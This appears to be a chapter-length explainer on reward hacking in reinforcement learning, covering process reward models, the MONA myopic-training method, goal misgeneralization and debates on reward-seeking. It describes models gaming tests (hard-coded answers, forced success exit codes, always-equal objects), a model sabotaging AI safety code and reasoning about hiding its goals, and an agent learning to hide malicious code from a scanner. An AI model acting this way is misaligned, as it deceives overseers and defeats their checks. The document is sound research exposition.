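With the sum, a wrong answer makes planning more likely and solving less likely. If the model had stopped after step 3, its total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54, and more planning would have raised it further. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to write only "thinking" steps. In one case, the model listed seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression, each describing what to do, and never put in the numbers.

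The minimum makes every step up to the worst one less likely, and extra planning can't raise it. But an answer can still get a higher minimum by stopping early. The three planning steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the full answer. An extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so the rule favors answers with few steps.

### Three kinds of hacking

Besides answers that only plan, Cheng and colleagues found two hacks that involve very few steps. One came from their first baseline, which subtracted the group's average step reward once for every remaining step and so penalized answers with more steps. Their program split answers into steps at blank lines, so the model learned to leave out blank lines and write everything as one long step. A different baseline fixed this.

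In the other, the model answered with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing instead of a solution, and the PRM gave these answers high scores. A PRM of this type scores each step from the problem and the text so far, so its scores can't reflect that no solution will follow. Even with the minimum, this hack appeared in every experiment that used only PRM rewards.

Training remained stable much longer with the minimum than with the sum. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained with the sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, below the 39.5% it scored before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and hacking began at step 270 when the PRM was the only source of reward. To reach the same accuracy on one test, MATH-500, runs that used the PRM and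 the minimum needed about 30% as many steps as runs trained on checked final answers.

Cheng and colleagues also added checked final answers for a tenth of the problems. This produced their best model, which scored 82.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, and 53.3% on average.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC23 | Average of the other four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Checked answers only | 60.0% | 45.3% |
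| PRM only, with the minimum | 60.0% | 45.4% |
| PRM and 10% checked answers, with the minimum | 82.5% | 46.0% |

Almost all of the last row's advantage comes from AMC23, where the jump from 60% to 82.5% is only nine of 40 problems. The paper reports an average of 49.3% over all five tests for the PRM-only model, but that model's individual scores average 48.3%, the same as with checked answers only. The evidence that the minimum speeds up learning and delays collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces a better final model. However, the combined method also had the highest average with two other base models.

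Checked answers also caused a problem in a separate run with doubled process rewards. The model began to write long, repetitive answers that the checker marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these answers a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model switched to repeating itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

### A less reassuring replication

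Gadetsky and colleagues used the same code and the minimum with a different PRM, also trained on the human marks in PRM800K. They repeated each experiment three times. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began hacking in fewer than 50 iterations, and adding checked answers for 10% of the problems didn't prevent this. With a smaller model, one run collapsed sooner with the checked answers than without them. The models eventually wrote empty or nearly empty answers, which the PRM scored at about 0.65.

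This shows that the minimum can fail quickly with another PRM, even with some checked answers. It doesn't refute the case against the sum, which Gadetsky and colleagues didn't test. Their PRM-only runs also used twice the original learning rate.

A PRM trained without human marks was more resistant to hacking. It was trained using an existing language model, which judged many solutions together and gave the probability that each step was correct. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training on this PRM's scores alone with no sign of hacking, and the smaller one scored 4 percentage points higher on average than when trained with checked answers. A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, started hacking after about 100 iterations. When asked to find a coefficient of a parabola through two points, it wrote one sentence saying it would start by using the points, then stopped, and the PRM gave this response a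 score of 0.98.

To explain the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM with the ordinary supervised method, but on marks from the new PRM instead of from people. The empty answers disappeared, and the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step. So the kind of hack seems to depend mainly on the marks a PRM learns from, and less on how it learns from them.

### Other ways to combine step scores

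Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for adding steps. *rePIRL* (2026) does this when training its process reward model, to reduce hacking. But an average can stay high despite a serious mistake. If nine steps score 0.9 and one scores −0.7, the average is 0.74, although the one bad step may make the answer wrong.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) instead trains the PRM so that its step scores depend closely on the final outcome. In the paper's experiments, two other kinds of PRM led to quickly rising reward while the answers became repetitive and less accurate. This did not happen with the paper's method.

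Potential-based shaping is another solution. If Φ is the estimated chance of success after each step and γ = 1, the reward for a step is the change in that chance, so repeating a critique adds no reward unless it raises the estimate. *TACO* rewards tool use this way, by comparing whether the model can answer correctly before and after a tool call. The paper uses the theorem to support the form of the reward but doesn't claim a full guarantee, because GRPO's normalization departs from the theorem's setting. If training includes the final estimate in the reward instead of setting it to 0, a model that fools the estimator keeps the reward.

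*SHAPE* (2026) uses potentials with a discount that depends on the length of the reasoning, to discourage long answers that make little progress. The theorem requires the shaping reward and the return to use the same discount, so a separate discount for length can change which answer is best. That may be acceptable if the designer wants shorter answers.

A simpler approach is to remove the process reward after the agent has learned the behavior it encourages. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit video, with process rewards for habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. When the weight on these rewards was fixed, they kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced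 the problem. The process rewards still changed how the agent worked much more than they changed its score, which averaged 0.568 across three types of task with the lowered weight, compared with 0.559 for training on the outcome alone.

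## Limiting how far reward travels back

A designer can limit how far back reward travels by stopping later rewards from reaching earlier actions. Adding rewards for intermediate steps gives the learner more credit to pass back but doesn't set this limit. The limit makes the learner less able to connect an action with a delayed result, but it also blocks reward hacks that depend on that connection.

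### One-step and multi-step hacks

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy earns a high return, and at least two of its steps are necessary for that return but not sufficient on their own.

If the parcel robot finds a loose label and shows it to the scanner, the hack takes one step. Suppose instead that every label is stuck to its parcel, and the robot can pull one off only as it leaves cell 1. Pulling off the label earns no reward, but it lets the robot show the label in cell 2, collect a reward of 1 and keep the parcel.

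With practice, the value of removing the label approaches 0.9, compared with 0.81 for leaving it on and delivering the parcel. The robot learns to remove labels only because it passes credit back from the scan.

Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch. Longer sequences give the agent more possible strategies, and its early actions can undermine the checks on its later ones. The agent may also reach situations that people don't understand well enough to judge.

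A step here ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. For a language model, a step is usually one whole reply or one tool call, so a hack contained in a single reply is a one-step hack, however many tokens it takes.

### Myopic optimization

*Myopic optimization* trains each action only on its immediate reward, which is the same as setting γ to 0. In the boat race, a low discount factor still gave weight to the nearest target, but with γ = 0 no later reward affects the present action. Pulling off the label therefore has a value of 0, so training does not reinforce it.

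Training doesn't teach the robot to step forward in cell 1 either, because that step earns nothing immediately. The robot would learn to step forward in cell 3, where the reward comes at once, but it might never get there.

### Adding an overseer's judgment

MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. An overseer judges how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and training adds this judgment, the *approval*, to the immediate reward. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a hand-written rule. The two objectives for the action at time t are:

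Ordinary reinforcement learning: maximize r(s_t, a_t) + E[γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …]

MONA: maximize r(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)

Here r^A is the approval. It replaces the later rewards, so the agent's foresight has to come from the overseer.

Suppose the robot's overseer knows how to deliver parcels but has never thought of the label trick. The overseer gives stepping forward an approval of 0.81, the discounted value of an honest delivery. Pulling off the label seems pointless and might get the parcel lost, so the overseer gives that action 0.5.

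| Action in cell 1 | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Immediate reward only | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward with the label on | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Step forward and pull the label off | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.81 | 0 | 0.73 |

MONA trains the robot to leave the label on, although the overseer doesn't know what removing it would lead to. For the ordinary learner, waiting is worth 0.81 because the robot can still remove the label one step later.

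Approval is a form of reward shaping, but it isn't meant to preserve the best policy for the measured reward. In this example, the best policy for earning scans is the hack. MONA also differs from the usual way of training with a process reward model, which scores each step but then adds up the scores, so an early step can still gain credit by making later scores easier to earn.

The agent can do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval is the expected value of continuing with an expert's policy, MONA's policy earns at least as much as the expert's. Suppose the expert is the coin-tossing robot, which waits half the time and earns an average of 0.609 from cell 1. The approval is then 0.9 × 0.744 = 0.67 for stepping forward and 0.9 × 0.609 = 0.55 for waiting. The trained robot always steps forward, so it earns 0.81, while a perfect imitation of the expert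 would earn 0.609.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues formalize the safety argument with a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from each action or state to whatever it affects. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training credits to the action.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects a state, which affects the next one, and every state affects a reward that training counts. The theorem therefore implies that the agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from the present step to the end of the episode. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action directly affects, the immediate reward and the approval. Its action may still change later states and rewards, but training doesn't count those rewards when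 crediting that action.

Because the overseer's approval counts toward the reward for each action, a MONA agent still has an incentive to make a poor action look good to the overseer, but not to use one step to prepare to win more approval at a later one.

### Easy tests and bad code

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash short programming problems. The model first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with its expected output, and then wrote code to solve the problem. A frozen copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not instructed to check how much of the problem they covered. The code earned a reward for the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. A separate set of held-out tests measured whether the code worked.

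The model was already good at such problems, so it was prompted to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also affected how the model learned to write tests.

Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both get a rating of 0.9. The experiment gave test ratings a weight of 0.1, so each set earns 0.09 from its rating. If the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones, ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.69 and the easy tests with 1.09. MONA credits each set with 0.09.

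Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward than MONA but much worse code, which did poorly on the held-out tests. On one problem, which asked for a sorted list, the MONA agent sorted the list, while the ordinary agent repeated the same test ten times with a list that was already in order. The ordinary agent's code returned the list unchanged, which passed every test and saved eight characters.

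The two agents' tests began to differ before the hack was obvious. On a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why MONA avoided easy tests if easy and thorough tests earned the same rating. Lindner replied that MONA doesn't push the model toward easy tests, and the model didn't tend to write them at the start. He also thought the rater probably favored thorough tests a little, despite its instructions, as a person might. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show how well MONA works when the overseer has no preference.

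In a second task, the model was supposed to ignore nationality when making loan decisions. It learned to use nationality under ordinary training but not under MONA.

### A camera and two boxes

The third experiment used a four-by-four grid, where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first.

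Farquhar and colleagues varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards count toward an action. At a horizon of 1, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew toward the full 50 steps, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the trick took fewer steps and eventually from all of them.

The horizon at which the hack returns depends on how many steps the hack takes. Pulling off the label brings reward one step later, so a horizon of 2 is enough for the agent to learn that trick again. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it still did not hack at longer horizons.

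In the main version, the approval came from the values of a policy that pushes in only one box. With random noise added to these values, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even then, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the hack, a range Lindner recalled as roughly 5 to 15 steps in one case. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

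Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. They started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. MONA must therefore also change which behavior training reinforces.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, though. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on successive steps, and another gives −1, 10 and −100.

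| Rewards counted | First path | Second path |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | −1 |
| Two steps | −9 | 9 |
| All three steps | 91 | −91 |

An agent with a horizon of 1 happens to choose the better path, while one with a horizon of 2 chooses the worse one. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could prepare a long hack because the first step happens to give a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, but because it is possible, they could not prove that a short horizon rules out hacks above a certain length.

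### When approval depends on outcomes

The overseer's approval has to be a forecast. If it depends on what happens after the action, the later reward still reaches the earlier action through the approval. Suppose the parcel robot's overseer waits until each run ends, then bases its approval of the first action on the discounted reward for the scan. Pulling off the label then gets an approval of 0.9, so the robot learns the hack again.

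Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. After the agent's first step, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the agent's step. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to influence the frozen model, and loan decisions again depended on nationality.

They describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

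| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts whether it will help the agent, without seeing the agent's next actions | Excludes plans whose benefit the overseer can't foresee |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | They may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
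| Finishes the task and uses the resulting reward | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Has nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | Is equivalent to ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't produce or carry out themselves.

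### Approval can be wrong

Myopic training can still reinforce the first step of a hack if people judge actions by forecasting their results. Filan raised this argument, which Richard Ngo had made in 2020. People often judge an action by imagining its result and asking whether they like that result. If they would misjudge the real result, they may also misjudge the imagined one and approve the first step toward it.

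Filan and Lindner worked out that the danger depends on how much the overseer foresees. An overseer who doesn't see that pulling off a label leads to a scan has no reason to approve of it. One who foresees the whole trick will disapprove. But an overseer who correctly predicts the scan, without realizing that the parcel will stay with the robot, may approve. In Filan's example, an AI sets up a company, and a person might correctly predict that the company will make money without foreseeing that it will do so dishonestly.

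Lindner accepted that MONA can fail in this way and had no general solution, but thought such partial foresight was less likely than the other two cases. Training also has to reach the bad strategy through small changes, each of which must get more approval than the ordinary alternatives. Preparations for a hack often look strange, and even an overseer who can't explain what is wrong may give them a lower score.

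That reply is weaker if the overseer's mistakes are consistent. The noise in the camera experiment was random, so it didn't favor preparations for the hack over other actions. Lindner called random noise fairly benign and left open whether human judgment has biases that would reward such preparations.

Approval that a program learns from examples may be too weak to teach the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, trained two classifiers, one to predict the intended behavior and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The first two rows below come from the original experiment's published data, and the third is Heath's best run with learned approval.

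| Training with PPO | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails to push in one box has little chance to push in two. Heath trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced either a competent agent or a new hack.

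### One-step hacks remain

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from learning an action that earns too much reward immediately. If a label falls off by accident, showing it in cell 2 brings a reward of 1, while carrying the parcel onward brings an approval of 0.9. The robot will learn to show the label unless the overseer gives showing it an approval below −0.1.

The coding agent sometimes found a hack of this kind. It wrote code that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer, instead of solving the problem. The penalty for long code helped discourage this, but MONA's short horizon did not. A chatbot that flatters its user is another example, since one reply is enough to win a high rating.

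Farquhar and colleagues reply that people can more easily detect and fix a hack that fits into one step. They therefore advise keeping each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. For example, Lindner suggested letting an agent work on a research task for an hour and then judging its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. The limit may be hard to set for a very capable agent, which could do more damage in an hour.

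### Good strategies nobody foresees

An overseer may also fail to recognize a good strategy. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find it difficult, if not impossible, to produce such a move. In Go, the reward is exactly what the designer wants, so limiting the learner doesn't make it safer. But when the reward may be wrong, an overseer can't easily tell a brilliant strategy from a hack that nobody understands.

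Filan thought Move 37 was a less damaging example than it seems, because the commentators found it strange but didn't dismiss it. Some opening moves that Go programs discovered make sense to people who look about ten moves ahead, in a game of about 200. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgment, to measure how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner expected such a program to miss some exceptional moves but thought it might still become much better than any human player.

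Good approval also takes a lot of resources to produce. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require expertise and careful annotation, and that each added reward gives the model something new to exploit. MONA saves some computation by not passing rewards back, but Lindner thought producing the approval would probably take more resources than this saves.

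### Plans that do not come from the reward

A model can plan ahead even if its training rewards each step separately. Language models, for example, learn to write coherent paragraphs by predicting one token at a time. If earlier training has given a model some lasting aim, it might pursue a multi-step hack to serve that aim.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this and claim only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning itself would add. Lindner gave the same answer to the objection that a scheming agent could do perfectly well under MONA. Such an agent could be a possible result of training, but MONA makes training less likely to produce one.

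### When to use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of early 2025. Those systems were too weak, and the stakes too low, to justify the likely loss of performance, and developers could usually notice a hack and correct the reward. They recommended improving monitoring first, and using MONA later if systems became capable enough to hide their hacks or prevent people from correcting them.

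Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Training against a weak monitor can teach a model to avoid detection instead of the bad behavior. For example, an agent that loses reward whenever a scanner detects malicious code might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

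The evidence for MONA still comes mostly from tasks built to contain a multi-step hack. Both language-model tasks had only two steps. The team had tried more complex settings, but the language models of the time explored them too poorly for reinforcement learning to work. Lindner named realistic demonstrations as the most important follow-up. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed MONA as a remedy for deception by agents. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) tests a different remedy and leaves multi-turn hacks to future work.

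### Other uses of short horizons

Researchers had used short horizons for other purposes before MONA. In 2012, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone studied agents that learned from human feedback and optimized for near-term feedback. In 2016, Nan Jiang and colleagues showed that a shorter planning horizon can help an agent whose model of the world is inaccurate, because the agent has fewer chances to exploit the model's errors. Lindner pointed out that training on human preferences is already close to MONA when it scores one reply at a time.

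A similar idea has appeared in image generation. Diffusion models create an image by removing noise over many steps, and training often scores only the finished image and applies that score to every step. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes reward hacking, such as repetitive images, to this uniform feedback and proposes optimizing the steps individually. Like other ways of assigning credit more finely, this can't correct a score that is too high for the wrong images.

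*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes a method that raises the reward by rewriting the model's instructions instead of changing its weights, so any resulting hack tends to appear in the instructions in plain language. Deleting those passages reduced the unwanted behavior while keeping legitimate improvements. The method doesn't require an overseer to judge every step, but someone has to recognize the hack in the text, whereas MONA can work even if nobody recognizes the hack.

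## What goal the trained system learns

Suppose the scanner was at the far end of every corridor in which the parcel robot trained, and the designer then moves it to an alcove beside cell 1. The robot carries the parcel past the alcove to the far end and stops at a blank wall. It steers as well as before, but the goals "take the parcel to the scanner" and "take the parcel to the end of the corridor" earned identical rewards throughout training, so the data did not favor the first goal over the second.

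*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep their abilities in a new environment but earn little reward, because they appear to pursue something other than the reward they trained on. This failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, can happen even when the reward is exactly right. The table compares it with the failures in earlier sections.

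| Failure | What the robot does | Reward in training | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | Shows the scanner a loose label and keeps the parcel | High | A different reward |
| Wrong value estimate | Waits in cell 2 because it underrates cell 3 | Lower than it could be | More experience with the same reward |
| Goal misgeneralization | Carries the parcel past the moved scanner | High | Training runs with the scanner in other places |

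The last two overlap. Once the scanner has moved, the robot's estimate of 1 for cell 3 is also wrong, but it was right on every training run, so no TD error exposed the problem.

Calling this a failure of goals assumes that the robot has one. Langosco and colleagues test this assumption by comparing p_agt(τ), the probability that an agent pursuing some reward would produce a path τ, with p_dev(τ), the probability that a policy with no goal would. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized its moves and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in most of the research below, a system's "goal" is inferred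 from its behavior.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on computer-generated levels that varied a great deal but always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated this training with 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps.

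When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. An agent that couldn't see coins would still collect a few by accident, because some lie on that route. The trained agents missed the coin less often than that, so it apparently had some influence on their behavior.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and more randomization helped further. A rough calculation suggests why so little randomization can be enough. If running right hits the coin by accident in half of the randomized levels, an agent that ignores coins loses its reward in 1% of all levels. That loss is small, but nothing offsets it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

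Varying the reward's location during training helped less in mazes. Agents trained with cheese always in the top right corner learned to head for that corner, and so did agents trained with cheese scattered around it, unless the area it was scattered over was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic. Across 950 images from the game, its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic assigned high value to being at the end wall, but the policy had learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The two never conflicted in training because every episode ended at the wall. Even a complete understanding of the values that assign credit would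 therefore not have been enough to predict what the policy would do.

A step toward the reward can also become the goal without any shaping bonus. In another game, agents got a reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up one key. The agents trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

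### Turner's argument

These agents pursued walls, corners and keys, and none pursued reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we should generally expect this. Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The parcel robot would be one if it preferred a scan with no delivery to a delivery with the scanner switched off. Turner's argument against expecting such systems has four premises.

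1. Reward is a training signal. In a policy-gradient method, it makes some actions more likely in some situations, but it doesn't give the policy the aim of getting reward.
2. Training builds on whatever already guides the behavior. If a robot puts trash away because it recognizes trash, reward strengthens the recognizing and the putting away. A plan to get reward has to influence an action before reward can strengthen that plan.
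3. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects just as strongly. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, yet most people care more about other things.
4. A capable system that already aims to put trash away has a reason to leave its reward button alone, because pressing it would train the system to press buttons instead.

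The first premise follows from the mathematics, and CoinRun illustrates the third. The second is less certain because a gradient update changes whichever parameters most affect the probability of the action, and these may not be the ones that produced it. In November 2022, Turner withdrew the general claim that policy-gradient methods reinforce the computations that preceded the reward, and in 2023 limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. The fourth premise holds only if the system acquires another goal first and understands how training would change it.

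Turner also answers the objection, based on convergence proofs for Q-learning, that the learner should eventually seize the button if doing so earns the most reward. The proofs require the learner to keep trying every action in every state, and Turner points out that no real robot does this, since some actions would destroy it. This is a good reply to the theorem, but it is less reassuring about exploits that a model can find by chance and that GRPO amplifies after very few successes.

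### Gaming a test and seeking reward

Language models now often game their tests, and some readers took this as a refutation of Turner's essay. Turner has since replied that the essay was about *reward optimization*, which means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that computes it. Turner classifies hard-coding the expected answers to a test as specification gaming instead.

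Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic experiment that trained a model on increasingly serious kinds of gaming and then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong, general tendency to tamper, but weaker evidence about motive, because a model trying to get reward might miss the opportunity or expect to be caught. Turner would also count a model as optimizing reward if it chose ordinary actions because they earn reward, and the experiment didn't test for that.

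A model's written reasoning doesn't settle what goal it learned either. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems. Or it may be seeking reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments, that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before the system had learned anything about reward. That may be true of a robot that starts from nothing, but a language model is trained on text about reward, graders and reward hacking before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-directed reasoning that is already there. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may also learn from their training text that smart AI systems are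 supposed to want reward.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer on its own, and has specified what would count as one. Given a clear choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, the system would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Neither behavior would count if someone had instructed or deliberately trained the system to maximize reward. Turner also makes a prediction about whether such behavior would persist without the influence of text about badly behaved AI.

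### Byrnes on ambiguous reward

Byrnes (2022), in *The alignment problem*, considers a different kind of learner, a brain-like system that imagines plans and evaluates them with a learned value function before acting. Such a system might assign a high value to tampering without ever having tried it.

Byrnes first argues that many value functions fit the same history of rewards. For example, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying can produce identical data. The value function "I like it when there's a ground-truth reward signal" fits every possible history. In CoinRun, a designer can separate the coin from the wall by moving the coin, but no training reward can arrive without the reward signal, so more varied training can't rule out that value function in the same way. A learner won't necessarily adopt it, though. The coin and the wall both fit CoinRun's rewards perfectly,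 and the learner's own tendencies favored the wall.

Second, credit can go only to concepts the system has. In Byrnes's example, Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and the victim then becomes nervous around Jessa. Byrnes counts human superstitions as failures of the same kind. If the parcel robot has no concept of a recipient, its value function can't favor the recipient having the parcel, and the credit will go to something it does represent, such as the scanner. A language model has concepts of both recipients and graders, which makes both the intended goal and reward-seeking easier to learn.

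The third is a dilemma. Suppose the robot could open a panel in cell 2 and set its own reward to 100. A value function that predicts reward perfectly would rate this plan at 100, against 0.9 for carrying the parcel onward, so the robot would open the panel. If the value function rates the panel below 0.9, the robot keeps delivering, but only because the value function underestimates the panel's reward. An update that corrected this error would lead the robot to open the panel instead of delivering the parcel. Byrnes concludes that designers should judge an update by whether it brings the system closer to what they intended, even when it makes the system predict reward less accurately.

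In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes asks whether developers could stop updating a system's desires before those desires match the reward function too closely. Stopping too soon would leave mistakes like the CoinRun agent's uncorrected, and Byrnes offers no neat solution. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that rewards based only on outward behavior lead to scheming, since a system earns the same reward for being honest as for deceiving without getting caught.

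These arguments don't transfer directly to today's language models. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes says that these models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, and he warns against extrapolating from them to brain-like systems or vice versa.

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) suggests a way out of the dilemma, which is that for people and animals, a reward signal is evidence about what is valuable, much as the image on the retina is evidence about how far away something is. An agent built this way would have no reason to open the panel, because it would know that the resulting 100 was misleading evidence. But standard reinforcement learning treats the reward itself as the target, so someone would have to design or train an agent to treat it as evidence. The agent would also need some other source of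 information to recognize a misleading signal. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that learning fails if the signal is systematically wrong, as when sweetness stands in for healthy food.

### The case for expecting reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) present the opposing case, drawing on work by Skalse and colleagues, Richard Ngo and Joe Carlsmith. They define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does, as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. They expect more reinforcement learning to produce more reward-seeking.

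They first argue that training on many tasks can keep strengthening the habit of working out what the grader wants, because that helps with almost all of them, while a habit such as checking for off-by-one errors helps with only some. In an essay, Turner concedes that a broad curriculum might do this, but replies that the same curriculum selects just as strongly for actually doing the tasks.

That reply holds only while the grader is right. Suppose the robot trains in ten buildings, one of which has loose labels. Starting from cell 2, a robot that aims at deliveries earns 0.9 in every building. One that aims at scans earns 0.9 in nine buildings and 1 in the tenth, for an average of 0.91. The difference is small, but training always favors aiming at scans. Ajeya Cotra similarly argued in 2022 that if human raters make systematic mistakes, a model trained on their ratings will score higher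 if it aims at the ratings than if it aims at what the raters want.

When the grader is right, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, so training doesn't penalize the reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues add that models are learning more about how developers train them, which makes strategies aimed at the grader easier to find.

However, a robot with the narrow habit of using loose labels wherever it sees them also averages 0.91, so the extra reward doesn't show that training will produce a general interest in scans rather than a collection of tricks. Which one it produces depends on which is easier to learn, and experiments so far have given conflicting results.

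### From cheating on tests to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers first told a model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. One trick ends the program with a success code before any test runs, another creates an object that evaluates as equal to any value, and a third rewrites failed results as passes. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training in which these tricks worked.

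Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in tests unrelated to the cheating. When it worked as a coding agent on an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer. It also cooperated with malicious users. Standard safety training on chat conversations improved its behavior in chats, but much of its misconduct in agent tasks remained.

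The most informative result came from telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated on more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The rewarded event and most of the behavior were the same with and without permission, but cheating broke the rules only when the model did not have permission.

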